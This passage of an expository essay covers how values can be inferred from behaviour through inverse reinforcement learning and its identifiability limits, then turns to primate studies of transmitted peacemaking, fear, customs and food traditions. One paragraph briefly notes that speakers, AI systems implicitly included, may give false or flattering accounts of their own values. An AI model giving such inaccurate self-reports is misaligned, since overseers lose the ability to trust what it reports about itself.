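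2. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. One is that the agent wants nothing and follows its policy mechanically. Another is that it values doing exactly what it does at each moment.
3. A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
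4. Therefore a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations.

Simplicity does not separate the perfect planner from the perverse one either, since reversing the signs adds very little to a program.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture the third and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. Someone might still find a short procedure for telling people's mistakes from their aims, though philosophers and economists have long looked for one. Even then, the problem of the reversed signs would remain.

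People can still infer values from behaviour. They judge one another's aims and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observers cannot get these assumptions from behaviour alone. A field researcher who takes a chimpanzee's scream as a sign that something is bad for the animal is relying on one.

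### What narrows the choice

Once an observer has assumed something about an agent's rationality, they can learn a lot about its values from varied observations. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward function that differ in patience or live in worlds that work differently. If the differences affect their choices in enough ways, the two policies together determine the reward function, except for a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. This works because any choice reflects both its immediate reward and what it leads to later, and changing the importance of the future lets the observer separate the two.

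Suppose the favour in the sharing example comes one step after the animal shares its food. An animal with a γ of 0.9 values the favour at 1.8, so even a selfish one scores 0.8 and shares. With a γ of 0.4, the favour is worth only 0.8. A selfish animal then scores −0.2 and keeps its food, while the caring one scores 2.3 and shares. Researchers could therefore compare patient and impatient animals instead of stopping repayment. But this would only work if the animals had the same values, and whether they do is often what a researcher wants to find out.

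An observer who can design the worlds an agent acts in needs only a few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method in which the number of worlds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. This result favours a few well-chosen experiments over years of watching animals in one place. The method does not solve the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, because a perverse agent would behave like its perfect counterpart in all of those worlds.

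#### Assumptions about mistakes

Most IRL methods allow for some mistakes by the agent. They commonly assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that the agent chooses better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it and β measures how consistently the agent picks the best option.

The mistakes then become evidence of the animal's values. When the companion repays sharing and β is 1, the caring animal shares 97 per cent of the time and the selfish animal 73 per cent, so an observer could tell them apart without stopping the repayment. But a caring animal that is less consistent, with a β of about 0.29, would also share 73 per cent of the time. The observer therefore has to know how error-prone the animal is to infer from its errors how much it cares.

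Young animals and infants pose a further difficulty because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer knowing only that a learner has no regret, meaning that on average it ends up doing about as well as the best fixed policy. In general, the observer can find out which action the learner prefers most in each situation, but not how it ranks the others. Under stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate the whole reward function.

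Assumptions of this kind can be good enough for practical use. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers applied IRL to 110 million Google Maps trips and used the inferred preferences to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But the things travellers might care about, such as time, distance and safety, are fairly clear in advance, while motives for sharing or gentleness are harder to list.

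#### Varied company

Values are also harder to infer from social behaviour, because each agent's rewards may depend on what happens to the others. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from social behaviour, acknowledges that when agents' interests only partly conflict, behaviour does not determine their rewards without further assumptions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for rewards that would lead to nearly the same strategic behaviour, rather than trying to recover the exact ones.

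*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) makes progress by assuming a particular form of altruism, in which an agent's reward is its own intrinsic reward plus λ times the average intrinsic reward of its companions. The agent is selfish if λ is 0, cares about the others if λ is positive, and wants to harm them if λ is negative. The sharing example has the same form, with λ as the weight.

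The main theorem shows that if each agent plays in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can determine every agent's λ exactly, and its intrinsic rewards up to a constant. An observer who sees only one group could mistake an agent's concern for its companion for a private taste that happens to benefit the companion. In a group with different members, the same concern leads to different behaviour, while the private taste stays the same.

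Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on random games with 512 situations, each played by groups of three drawn from a pool of four agents. They scaled the errors so that random guessing scored 1. Their best method had an error of 0.024 in estimating altruism when it saw every possible group, and 0.352 when it saw the same amount of play from only one group. Another of their methods did almost as well with one group as with several, but it was unreliable in games with four players. The simulated agents also met the model's assumptions that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, whereas a real monkey may be kind to its sister and hostile to a rival.

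### When the observer's model is wrong

No model of a person or an animal will be exactly right, so it matters which errors an observer can afford. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Skalse explains that the answer varies a great deal:

- A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the agent's best policies if the agent makes mistakes of a different kind, provided that every action has some chance and the best ones are the most frequent. It can also be wrong about β and still rank all policies correctly.
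- A method that assumes perfect choices has no such tolerance for error.
- None of the usual methods can tolerate a wrong discount factor, or a wrong idea of what the agent's actions lead to, except in trivial worlds.

In the sharing example, an error about patience can mislead the observer. A selfish animal with a γ of 0.9 shares because it expects a favour one step later. An observer who thinks its γ is 0.4 calculates that a selfish animal would keep the food, and wrongly concludes that this one cares about its companion. Such errors are likely in practice. Most IRL methods assume that a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay, but people's choices fit a different curve better. A human observer may also have little idea what a monkey expects to happen after it shares.

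Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards, but they did not show how often this happens. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors and better models reduced them.

Some researchers are therefore trying to build more realistic models. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. On such a model, an animal that keeps feeding a companion that never repays it might have forgotten what the companion did last time. The method still assumes that the observer and the agent both know how the world works.

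### Whether words escape the problem

Even if the chimpanzee could talk, asking it why it is gentle with infants might not reveal its values. Answering is also an action, and a speaker may have reasons to give a false or flattering answer. Even honest people can be unsure of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers change with the order of the questions, and a study in which some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. For these reasons, they reject the idea that an observer could simply rely on what people say about themselves.

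Asking people which of two courses of events they prefer would also leave some ambiguity, even if they answered with perfect honesty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where people usually choose the one they prefer. With unlimited comparisons, an observer can narrow down the reward function somewhat further than by watching behaviour, but still cannot detect a restricted form of shaping.

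Choices can also differ from preferences described in words. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers described a set of preferences to language models, then inferred preferences from the models' decisions. The models followed the broad priorities better than the exact balance between them. A behavioural model using the inferred preferences generally predicted new decisions better than one that assumed the language models would choose ideally according to the described preferences.

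Words are still very useful evidence. A researcher can ask a person, "Would you share if nobody repaid you?", but has to create that situation for an ape. Similarly, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks people for explanations where their demonstrations of a task leave their preferences unclear. People pay less attention to some aspects of a task when they demonstrate it, so their demonstrations reveal little about those aspects. Words are also behaviour that researchers have to interpret, but they can replace many of the experiments that animals and infants require.

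### Inferring a value without adopting it

An observer who overcame all these difficulties would know what the chimpanzee values, but would not necessarily share those values. Villin and Dimitrakakis illustrate this with a simulated kitchen in which three chefs work two at a time. Each chef gets rewards for cooking, delivering food or both, and most are slightly hostile to their colleagues. After inferring what each chef wanted, the researchers replaced one with an AI partner and set its altruism at levels from −8 to 8.

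The partner used its information about the remaining chef to help when the researchers set the number at the positive end of the scale, and to get in the way when they set it at the negative end. The inferred rewards did not determine which it would do.

When the researchers used an older method that inferred the chefs' rewards badly, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse. To help, the partner needed both an accurate estimate of the chef's rewards and an incentive to act on it.

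Engineers can give a machine a reason to pursue what it infers others want, but nobody does this for a young ape. The ape may work out that its elders want peace and use this knowledge only to avoid trouble. It may also come to enjoy peace through repeated friendly treatment, as in Heyes' account of the child who learns to stand for adults, without inferring what the elders want. An experiment showing that an animal can predict another's choices is therefore not evidence that it has adopted the other's values. To find out whether it has, researchers have to look at what the animal chooses for itself.

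## Experiments with captive animals

Researchers can choose a captive animal's companions, control what it sees them do, and later remove them. This lets researchers test whether a change in the animal's behaviour comes from exposure to others. Most of these experiments are about food or danger, but de Waal and Johanowicz's macaque experiment was about how monkeys treat one another, which is closer to values.

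### Rhesus monkeys that learned to make peace

When stumptail macaques make up after a fight, one monkey typically presents its hindquarters and the other clasps its haunches. De Waal and Ren (1988), in *Comparison of the reconciliation behavior of stumptail and rhesus macaques*, found that stumptails made peace at a high rate in every kind of relationship, and could not show that closer companions did so at a higher rate.

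In the experiment by de Waal and Johanowicz, the stumptails dominated the mixed groups, and physical aggression was rare. De Waal and Bonnie (2009) report in *In Tune with Others* that young monkeys of both species came to play, groom and sleep in huddles together. Over the five months the species shared, the rhesus monkeys gradually began to make up after fights three times as often as the control group. The difference lasted through six more weeks in which the researchers observed them with only other rhesus monkeys.

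Monkeys that spend a lot of time together will sometimes touch soon after a fight by coincidence. De Waal (2000), in *Primates*, describes the usual way to correct for this. Observers follow one of the opponents for about ten minutes after a fight, and for another ten minutes at a time when there has been no fight. A pair counts as attracted if the two make friendly contact sooner after the fight, and as dispersed if they do so sooner in the other period. The conciliatory tendency is then

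(attracted pairs − dispersed pairs) / all pairs.

The conciliatory tendency is the percentage of pairs that are attracted minus the percentage that are dispersed. If 40 pairs out of 100 are attracted, 10 are dispersed and 50 are neither, the tendency is 30 per cent. De Waal reports that the tutored rhesus monkeys had a conciliatory tendency three to four times that of the controls, so a general rise in friendly contact would not explain the difference.

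The control group shows that living with stumptails made the difference, but not which part of the experience was responsible. Housing another group of rhesus monkeys with a species that seldom makes peace would have helped to show whether the stumptails' peacemaking mattered.

There is less evidence that the change carried over to new situations. The rhesus monkeys made peace with each other when no stumptail was present, but this was still in the same kind of situation, after a fight. A monkey that valued peace might also tolerate a rival at a feeding place. De Waal and Johanowicz found that grooming declined over time, which does not suggest that the monkeys had become friendlier in general.

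The change persisted for six weeks without the tutors. A monkey that makes peace risks being attacked again, but the researchers did not increase that risk to see how much the monkeys would accept.

#### Other explanations

The rhesus monkeys' relationships may have changed instead of their values. De Waal describes an experiment in which pairs of longtail macaques could get popcorn only by sitting side by side at a dispenser. After this training, they were three times as likely to make up after a fight as untrained monkeys. Nobody had shown them how to make peace, yet the increase was as large as the one in the rhesus monkeys. Perhaps living under dominant stumptails made the rhesus monkeys more useful to one another. If so, they should have made up mainly with their most valued partners, whereas monkeys that had taken on the stumptails' attitude should have made up with almost anyone.

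They may also have learned that it was safe to approach an opponent, since aggression in the mixed groups was rare. If so, they gained a belief that helped them satisfy a wish for calm they already had.

Five quiet months may instead have made the monkeys less excitable. A change of temperament could still count as a transmitted value, but only if it made them seek peace rather than just react less to everything.

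### Fear learned by watching

Experiments on fear show in more detail how one animal's reaction can change another's. Wild-reared rhesus monkeys are usually afraid of snakes, while laboratory-reared monkeys usually are not. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* reproduces the summary of an experiment by Mineka, Keir and Price (1980), who tested ten monkeys of each kind by placing food on the far side of a snake. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

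Laboratory monkeys can acquire a fear of snakes by watching a frightened monkey. Mineka and Cook found that the more fear the frightened monkey showed, the more the observer showed while watching. In another experiment, all the observers were distressed during the first session, including those that could not see the snake. In later sessions, only those that could see it stayed afraid. Monkeys apparently get used to a companion's alarm unless they can connect it with something. If they can connect it with a snake, one session is enough to make them fear snakes.

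Olsson, Pärnamets and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Social learning of threat and safety* that learning about a threat by watching relies partly on the same mechanisms as learning from direct experience. The companion's alarm partly takes the place of pain. Fear learned this way can also last. In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* cites a 1984 experiment in which monkeys' fear had not diminished three months later.

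The monkeys' fear of snakes meets the three tests better than peacemaking does. It comes from exposure to others, it lasts after the monkey that modeled it is gone, and a frightened monkey will go without food to keep away from a snake. Wild-reared monkeys also fear objects that only look like snakes. Even so, an observer may already have wanted to stay safe and learned only that snakes are dangerous. The fear's persistence does little to settle this, because an animal that avoids snakes never finds out that the one in the laboratory is harmless.

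### Built-in limits on what can pass from one animal to another

For *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989), Cook and Mineka edited videotapes of frightened monkeys to change what the monkeys seemed to be reacting to. Some observer monkeys saw others apparently terrified of toy snakes or a toy crocodile, while the rest saw the same fear apparently directed at flowers or a toy rabbit. The observers came to fear the snakes and the crocodile, but not the flowers or the rabbit.

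In a 1990 follow-up, Cook and Mineka used the filmed snakes and flowers as cues in a task with food rewards. Monkeys learned about equally fast with either, so the flowers were not simply harder to notice or remember.

Laboratory monkeys learn from other monkeys to fear snakes more readily than they learn to fear some other objects. Bad experiences with snakes cannot explain the difference, since these monkeys have had none. They seem to inherit a readiness to fear some things more than others, but most hardly fear snakes until they have seen another monkey do so. The fear therefore depends on both inheritance and watching other monkeys. Species may differ in how selective this learning is, as some other animals learn fairly easily, by watching, to avoid harmless things.

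Values may have similar limits. Rhesus monkeys occasionally make peace without tutoring, so the stumptails may only have strengthened an existing tendency. If, in a reverse experiment, young stumptails grew up in groups that rhesus monkeys dominated and still made peace as often as before, that would suggest that macaques acquire peacefulness more easily than they lose it.

### How chimpanzees pass on a technique

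In 2005 Whiten, Horner and de Waal trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to get food from a device, teaching each chimpanzee a different method. Each method spread through the group where it was introduced, while a third group with no trained member failed to get the food. But every chimpanzee in a group could watch all the others, so the researchers could not tell who had learned from whom.

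Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006), in *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, had chimpanzees learn one after another to open a box with a door that they could either lift or slide. A trained chimpanzee opened the box in front of a second one and then left the room. If the second chimpanzee succeeded ten times alone, it became the model for a third, and so on.

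In one group the trained chimpanzee lifted the door, and so did the five that followed her. In the other, the trained chimpanzee slid it, and so did the next four. One of these four lifted the door once while acting as a model, but the chimpanzee watching her later only slid it. Of six control chimpanzees that had no model, three failed, two lifted the door and one slid it. If each of the nine learners had chosen a method by coin toss, the chance that all would match their group's model would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. Three-year-old children copied the method just as faithfully in two chains of eight. Horner and colleagues estimate that six chimpanzee generations would take about 90 years in the wild.

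These experiments show that chimpanzees can pass a method through several learners, but not that they passed on a value, because the chimpanzees wanted the food anyway. The control animals gave food grunts as they watched the experimenter load the box. Both methods led to the same food, so choosing one doesn't show a preference between outcomes. A chimpanzee that kept lifting the door when sliding it brought more food would be a more interesting case, though that might only be a strong habit.

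De Waal and Bonnie describe a more arbitrary task, in which chimpanzees had to carry pieces of plastic pipe to a container and drop them in. One group learned from its model to use a bucket and the other to use a chute, although both groups could use either container for the same reward. Here too, the chimpanzees learned a convention for getting food.

#### Whether the chimpanzees were conforming

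Some chimpanzees in the 2005 experiment discovered the other method but later went back to the one their group used. Whiten, Horner and de Waal took this as a sign of conformity. Van Leeuwen and Haun (2013), in *Conformity in nonhuman primates*, argue that the experiment's design could not show conformity.

Their main objection is that the group's method was also the one each chimpanzee had learned first and practised most. Chimpanzees tend to stick with what they know. In an earlier study, with no majority of chimpanzees to follow, they still preferred the first sequence of actions a human had shown them, even after finding that others worked. The experimenters had also introduced only one method into each group, so a chimpanzee could not choose between a majority and a minority. Only chimpanzees that had strayed from the group's method at some point counted as conformists.

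Van Leeuwen and Haun recommend that researchers let animals see more than one method and vary how many individuals use each. They cite an experiment by Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2012) that separated the number of chimpanzees using a method from how often they used it. The number of users influenced untrained chimpanzees, but repetition alone did not. This is better evidence that majorities matter to chimpanzees, though they may follow a majority only because it indicates what works.

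### Copying without an obvious reward

De Waal and Bonnie believe that primates often copy because they want to be like those they feel close to. If so, a learner might adopt its companions' behavior, and perhaps what they care about, without anyone rewarding it.

In one experiment, 13 capuchin monkeys each watched a companion open one of three boxes and then chose a box themselves. Random choices would have matched the companion's 33.3 per cent of the time. The monkeys matched it 44.6 per cent of the time when all the boxes were empty, 46.1 per cent when only the companion found food, and 70.8 per cent when both could find food.

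The copying without food is a small effect, and a monkey facing closed boxes may take another's choice as a hint about what is inside them. Evidence that friendship matters is mixed. When only the companion got food, monkeys copied 59 per cent of the time if they got on well with the companion and 45 per cent of the time otherwise, but the researchers found no such difference in the other two conditions.

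Some customs in captive groups have no evident connection with food. In 1992, a chimpanzee named Georgia at the Yerkes Primate Center took another female's hand while they groomed and raised it high. Researchers saw this about a dozen times in the first year, and Georgia always started it. Over the next decade it spread to all the adults in her group, while a second group in identical surroundings never did it. Among the closest quarter of pairs, more than half took it up, compared with 15 per cent of the least close quarter. Nearly every pair that took it up included a chimpanzee that had done it before.

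Rudolf von Rohr, Burkart and van Schaik (2010), in *Evolutionary precursors of social norms in chimpanzees*, suggest a simpler explanation for such grooming customs. A chimpanzee may use the local posture because its partner will understand it, which makes grooming easier to coordinate. This explanation fits less well with the cross-arm walk that Goldsborough and colleagues described in zoo chimpanzees in 2021, since an animal can walk oddly without a partner's cooperation.

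Even an arbitrary custom may be just a fashion unless the group's disapproval of those who break it helps sustain it, or the same preference shows up in other choices.

### Chimpanzees watching an attack on an infant

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues looked for disapproval more directly. Like Schmidt and Rakoczy, they focused on uninvolved bystanders, and they added that a bystander who objects may provoke the attacker. They expected that if chimpanzees had anything like a norm, it would concern harm to infants.

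In an experiment reported in 2015, captive chimpanzees watched films of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. Other films showed chimpanzees cracking nuts, chimpanzees hunting a colobus monkey, or adult males displaying and fighting. The viewers looked far longer at the attacks on the infant but were not generally more agitated.

The films of hunting and fighting make it unlikely that the chimpanzees were responding to violence alone. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues proposed that the chimpanzees had noticed a broken norm but reserve their emotional reactions for events in their own group. But the animals may have looked for a long time out of surprise or curiosity, since attacks on infants are unusual, and their lack of agitation gives little reason to think they disapproved.

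The experiment is not evidence of transmission, because it did not compare chimpanzees that had grown up among adults with different attitudes to infants. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suspect that norms against harm have an inborn basis. If so, a young chimpanzee might not need to learn a norm against harming infants from others.

### What captivity and small groups allow one to conclude

Captive experiments can show that exposure to others caused a change, but they are worse at showing how often this happens. Horner and colleagues could use only about half the chimpanzees from the earlier experiment in their chains, partly because some pairs did not get on. One female pushed her model aside before seeing a demonstration, then discovered the other method herself. The faithful chains therefore show what chimpanzees can pass on when they tolerate one another, and a tense group might pass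 on much less.

Group size matters more in experiments on social behaviour than in experiments on opening a door. Peacemaking involves at least two animals, so one unusually peaceable monkey can affect the way many of its companions' fights end. Ten monkeys living together therefore do not provide ten independent results, and an experiment on peacemaking needs several separate groups as well as many animals.

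Captive monkeys also cannot leave after a quarrel, which might give them more reason to make up. This may not be a serious problem, since de Waal cites one comparison that found no difference in conciliatory tendency between a captive and a wild population of the same species. Housing two species together is more artificial, and de Waal and Bonnie acknowledge that this limits what the macaque experiment can reveal about natural groups. However, in *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, de Waal (2004) sees a parallel in a wild baboon troop that stayed unusually peaceful for a decade.

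The macaque experiment also left open whether the rhesus monkeys could pass their peacefulness on. Researchers could find out with a procedure like the chimpanzee chains. They could house a few tutored monkeys with untutored young rhesus, remove the tutored ones after some months, and then bring in more newcomers. If the second newcomers also made peace unusually often, rhesus monkeys would be passing on the disposition without any stumptails to learn from.

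## Traditions of social behaviour in wild animals

Field researchers cannot assign wild monkeys to groups, but they can study males that migrate. Young male baboons and vervet monkeys leave the group they were born in and join another, while females usually stay. If an immigrant comes to behave like the locals, his genes and upbringing cannot easily explain the change, because both came from elsewhere. His new habitat might explain it, so researchers value comparisons between neighbouring groups, which tend to live in similar habitats.

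### The baboons of Forest Troop

Sapolsky and Share (2004), in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, describe a troop of olive baboons in Kenya's Masai Mara Reserve that became milder after a disease killed its more aggressive males. In the early 1980s this group, Forest Troop, slept about a kilometre from a tourist lodge. The lodge enlarged its open rubbish pit, and a neighbouring troop began to live off it. By 1982 many Forest Troop males were also going to the pit at dawn, where they had to compete with the other troop's males for food. The Forest Troop males that went were more aggressive than those that stayed away, though similar in age and rank.

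In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of bovine tuberculosis. By 1986 it had killed most of the neighbouring troop and every Forest Troop male that ate at the pit, which was 46 per cent of Forest Troop's adult males. No other member of Forest Troop died of it. The troop's ratio of females to males more than doubled, and its behaviour changed markedly.

The calmer behaviour alone is not evidence of transmission, since any group might become calmer if it lost its more aggressive males. The researchers moved to another troop and for several years only counted Forest Troop's members. When they observed it again in 1993, none of the adult males from the time of the outbreak remained. All the adult males had joined from other troops after 1986, yet the milder behaviour had persisted.

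The researchers measured the style by comparing Forest Troop in 1993–96 with Talek Troop, about 50 kilometres away, and with their own records of Forest Troop from before the outbreak. The two comparison sets did not differ significantly from each other. Because the earlier records come from the same troop, they make it less likely that something permanent about its home range kept the baboons mild.

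Males in Forest Troop were involved in aggressive incidents about as often as males in the comparison sets, and the top male kept his position for about a year in each, but the males differed in whom they picked on. In the comparison sets, about 80 per cent of the encounters in which one male gave way to another involved males more than two ranks apart, a significantly higher share than in Forest Troop. Such encounters usually mean that a high-ranking male is harassing one that poses no threat to him. High-ranking males in Forest Troop also gave way to very low-ranking ones unusually often.

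Forest Troop males attacked females less than other males did. They also groomed more with females and spent more time near females and young than the males of Talek Troop did. But males in neither troop made up with each other after fights, so the Forest Troop males' mildness differed from that of the rhesus monkeys that had lived with stumptails.

Low-ranking males also seemed to be under less stress. Before the outbreak, they had elevated resting levels of glucocorticoids, hormones that the adrenal glands release in response to stress, but in 1993–96 they did not. The researchers also used blowgun darts to inject males with a drug that causes anxiety, and with a harmless liquid on other days. The drug made low-ranking males in Talek Troop show more signs of anxiety, such as scratching and jaw grinding, but not those in Forest Troop. The observer did not know which injection a male had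 received, so expectations are unlikely to explain the result. These measures don't show what the high-ranking males cared about.

### How newcomers might have learned the style

Sapolsky and Share considered four ways in which the style could have passed to new males:

- Instruction. Residents reward newcomers for behaving mildly or punish them for behaving aggressively. Female cowbirds shape the song of young males in this way, by responding to the local version with a sexual display.
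- Observation. Newcomers watch the resident males and copy them.
- Facilitation. Females that males seldom harass become friendlier to males in general, and newcomers become less aggressive when females are friendly to them.
- Self-selection. Mild males are more likely to join a mild troop.

To choose between these, the researchers observed males that had transferred on known dates, each for at least two to six months. Five were newcomers to Forest Troop and 12 were in the comparison sets.

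The five newcomers attacked females and displaced them from feeding and resting places as often as newcomers did elsewhere. They therefore do not seem to have been milder when they arrived, which counts against self-selection. The researchers had also seen little sign that males systematically try out troops before choosing one. The males came from several surrounding troops, so shared inheritance does not explain the style either.

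The evidence did not fit well with the idea that residents instructed newcomers. Resident males treated newcomers much as resident males did elsewhere. They attacked newcomers no more often in the 20 minutes after a newcomer had been aggressive than at randomly chosen times, so they did not seem to be punishing aggression. The females did not seem to be training the newcomers either. They were no more likely to be friendly just after a newcomer had been friendly, and no less likely just after he had been aggressive.

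But the females were much friendlier to newcomers overall. They groomed newcomers sooner and more often than females in the comparison sets did, and sat closer to them. They treated newcomers much as they treated resident males. On Radiolab's *A Feast for Baboons* (2024), Sapolsky says that a newcomer waited six days on average for a female to groom him, compared with three months in a typical troop. He thinks females elsewhere hold back because a resident male might attack them for approaching a stranger.

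This leaves observation and facilitation. If newcomers learned by observation, they must have learned from how resident males treated females or one another, since the residents were no gentler than usual with the newcomers. Facilitation is puzzling because females were friendly to males that were still attacking them. Baboons can tell each other apart, so one might expect females to be friendly only to the males that left them alone.

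An unusual sex ratio, with many females and few males to compete for them, is not enough to make a baboon troop mild, though it may have helped in Forest Troop. Sapolsky and Share checked five published studies of troops with at least two adult females per male. On every measure they could compare, those troops were more like the comparison sets than like Forest Troop.

Five newcomers are too few to rule out instruction. Looking only at the next 20 minutes would also miss slower responses, such as the weeks of shunning that Fitzpatrick suggests for chimpanzees. Forest Troop is a single case, so nobody knows how often losing aggressive males would have such a lasting effect.

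### A style without a rule

If facilitation is the right explanation, the style keeps itself going:

1. Resident males seldom harass females.
2. The females are therefore relaxed, and friendly even to unfamiliar males.
3. A newcomer that females treat well gradually becomes less aggressive.
4. He becomes a resident that seldom harasses females, and the next newcomer meets the same conditions.

This cycle can continue without any baboon having an idea of how males ought to behave. Males only have to respond to being groomed, and females to being left in peace. Sapolsky says on Radiolab that the newcomers learn "we don't do stuff like that here", but his data can be explained without assuming that they think anything like this.

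Whether this is a norm depends on the definition. Westra and colleagues could accept it as one, but Fitzpatrick could not unless the males mentally represented a rule.

Whether the males had acquired a value depends on how lasting the change in them was. A male may be mild only as long as the females around him are friendly. Following him to a more typical troop would show whether this is so. Sapolsky and Share raise this question about males born in Forest Troop, which have to leave at puberty, but have no data on what became of them. They expect a lone male that stayed mild elsewhere to be at a disadvantage, but think two that moved together and were mild to each other might do well and even spread their mild style.

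They also expect the style to be fragile, because it could be destroyed by several aggressive males arriving at once, or by one male that exploited the others' mildness. The cycle has no obvious defence against such a male, since the females' friendliness does not seem to depend on how he behaves. A group that punished offenders might cope better with him.

Olive baboons and hamadryas baboons have different social structures. When researchers moved females of each species into groups of the other, the females adopted the new structure within hours, according to Sapolsky and Share. This shows that a female's social behaviour is not fixed by her species. But the change looks more like an adjustment to how others were treating her than a change in what she cared about. It would be better evidence of a value if a female kept some of her new habits after returning to her own species.

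### Pink corn and blue corn

In *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013) created local traditions on purpose, instead of waiting for an accident like the one that changed Forest Troop. (Erica van de Waal is not related to Frans de Waal, who ran the macaque experiment.) They gave four wild groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa, 109 animals in total, a box of pink maize and a box of blue maize per group, and made one of the two colours bitter with aloe leaves. Two groups learned to eat pink and two learned to eat blue.

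Some months later the researchers offered both colours again, without the aloe, to groups that now included infants that had never tasted either. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4* reports that 26 of the 27 infants first ate the local colour, which their mothers preferred. According to Live Science's *Everybody's Doing It*, one low-ranking mother ate the other colour, probably because she could not get at the favoured box. Her infant did the same, so it seems to have copied its mother rather than the majority.

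More surprisingly, seven of ten males that moved to a group with the opposite preference ate the local colour at first, and nine did so when no higher-ranking male was present. The one that kept to his old colour had become the top-ranking male in his new group, according to the University of St Andrews' *Culture vultures* (2013).

Infants with no preference of their own may simply eat where their mothers eat, but the males gave up a preference that had served them well. Whiten suggested at the time that locals often know best what to eat. On that account, the switch would be informational conformity, and the males need not have wanted to fit in.

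### Whether the males were following the majority

Critics accepted that the males had learned from others but doubted that the majority mattered to them. Van Leeuwen and Haun (2014) argued that researchers should separate the influence of a majority from animals' general tendency to be influenced by others. Van Leeuwen, Acerbi and colleagues applied this distinction to the vervets in *A reappreciation of 'conformity'*. If nine residents in ten eat pink maize, a newcomer who copies one of them at random will probably eat pink too, without having to notice which colour is more popular.

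In *Identifying and dissecting conformity in animals in the wild* (2016), Whiten and van de Waal replied that other rules were unlikely to explain the switch. The males had no female relatives in the new group to copy, and male vervets are poor at recognising which females rank highest. They also argued that it would be "rather perverse" for a male to copy one monkey at random when he could see many monkeys repeatedly making the same choice. The number of monkeys eating the local colour was correlated with the number of handfuls eaten (r = 0.67 over 12 sampling periods), so they thought it made little difference whether the majority was measured in monkeys or handfuls.

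Van Leeuwen and colleagues replied that the correlation does not distinguish copying the majority from other explanations. When most of a group eats pink food, most of its skilful, conspicuous or high-ranking members are likely to eat it too. Nobody had recorded which monkeys each newcomer watched.

They did concede that an animal's earlier experience matters. Suppose 70 per cent of residents eat pink. A naive animal that copies at random will choose pink 70 per cent of the time, so only a higher rate would show a bias towards the majority. But a male that already prefers blue should mostly stick to blue. If he chose pink even 70 per cent of the time, that would suggest the majority had influenced him, as long as nothing else had changed.

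For a migrating male, however, almost everything has changed. Van Leeuwen and colleagues propose a "reset hypothesis", in which a male in unfamiliar territory stops relying on what he knew and learns afresh from anyone he sees. They suggest letting a newcomer see a single resident eat while the others do nothing. If he then switches to what that resident ate, he does not need to see a majority eating it to change his choice.

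Later work gives the critics some support. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* reports that vervets at the same field site, when learning to handle an unfamiliar food, were influenced by which methods worked and by the rank of those they watched. The University of St Andrews' *Male monkeys take it where they can get it* (2018) reports that females in one study learned only from other females, while males were less selective. A male that learns from almost anyone would behave much as the reset hypothesis predicts. Primates also don't always switch when they move. In *Lack of conformity to new local dietary preferences in migrating captive chimpanzees*, Vale, Davis and colleagues, including van de Waal and Whiten, moved chimpanzees between groups and found that they did not take up the local preference.

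The dispute matters a lot for research on how conformity evolved, but less for whether values can pass between animals, because a male may only have been learning what was good to eat, whichever residents he copied.

### A preference that outlasted the group

Two small groups later split off from one of the blue-eating groups, so researchers could see whether the preference lasted without the other monkeys. In *Resilience of experimentally-seeded dietary traditions in wild vervets*, van de Waal, van Schaik and Whiten tested six animals seven months after they had left and three others after more than a year. Encounters with the old group were hostile, so the splinter groups had no chance to watch it feed.

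The six adult females among them had ranked low in the old group. Higher-ranking monkeys had kept them away from the blue maize, and they had often eaten pink, so they knew it tasted fine. Only one of them had ever tasted the bitter version. Yet in the first test after the split, they ate only blue maize.

To check that vervets do not simply like blue, the researchers tested seven low-ranking females from a pink-eating group, each alone or with only her own young. The females spent on average 99.7 per cent of their eating time on pink, much more than when they fed with the group, probably because nobody was keeping them from the favoured box. This is close to the comparison between private and public behaviour that would help to detect normative conformity, in which animals would eat the local colour less when alone.

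A group called Kubu, which had never received bitter maize, shows how arbitrary such a preference can be. In its first test the top-ranking male ate pink maize, while the top-ranking female ate blue and others joined her. In the second test the male switched to blue. Over seven tests, the group's preference for blue was about as strong as that of the groups that had learned from a bitter taste.

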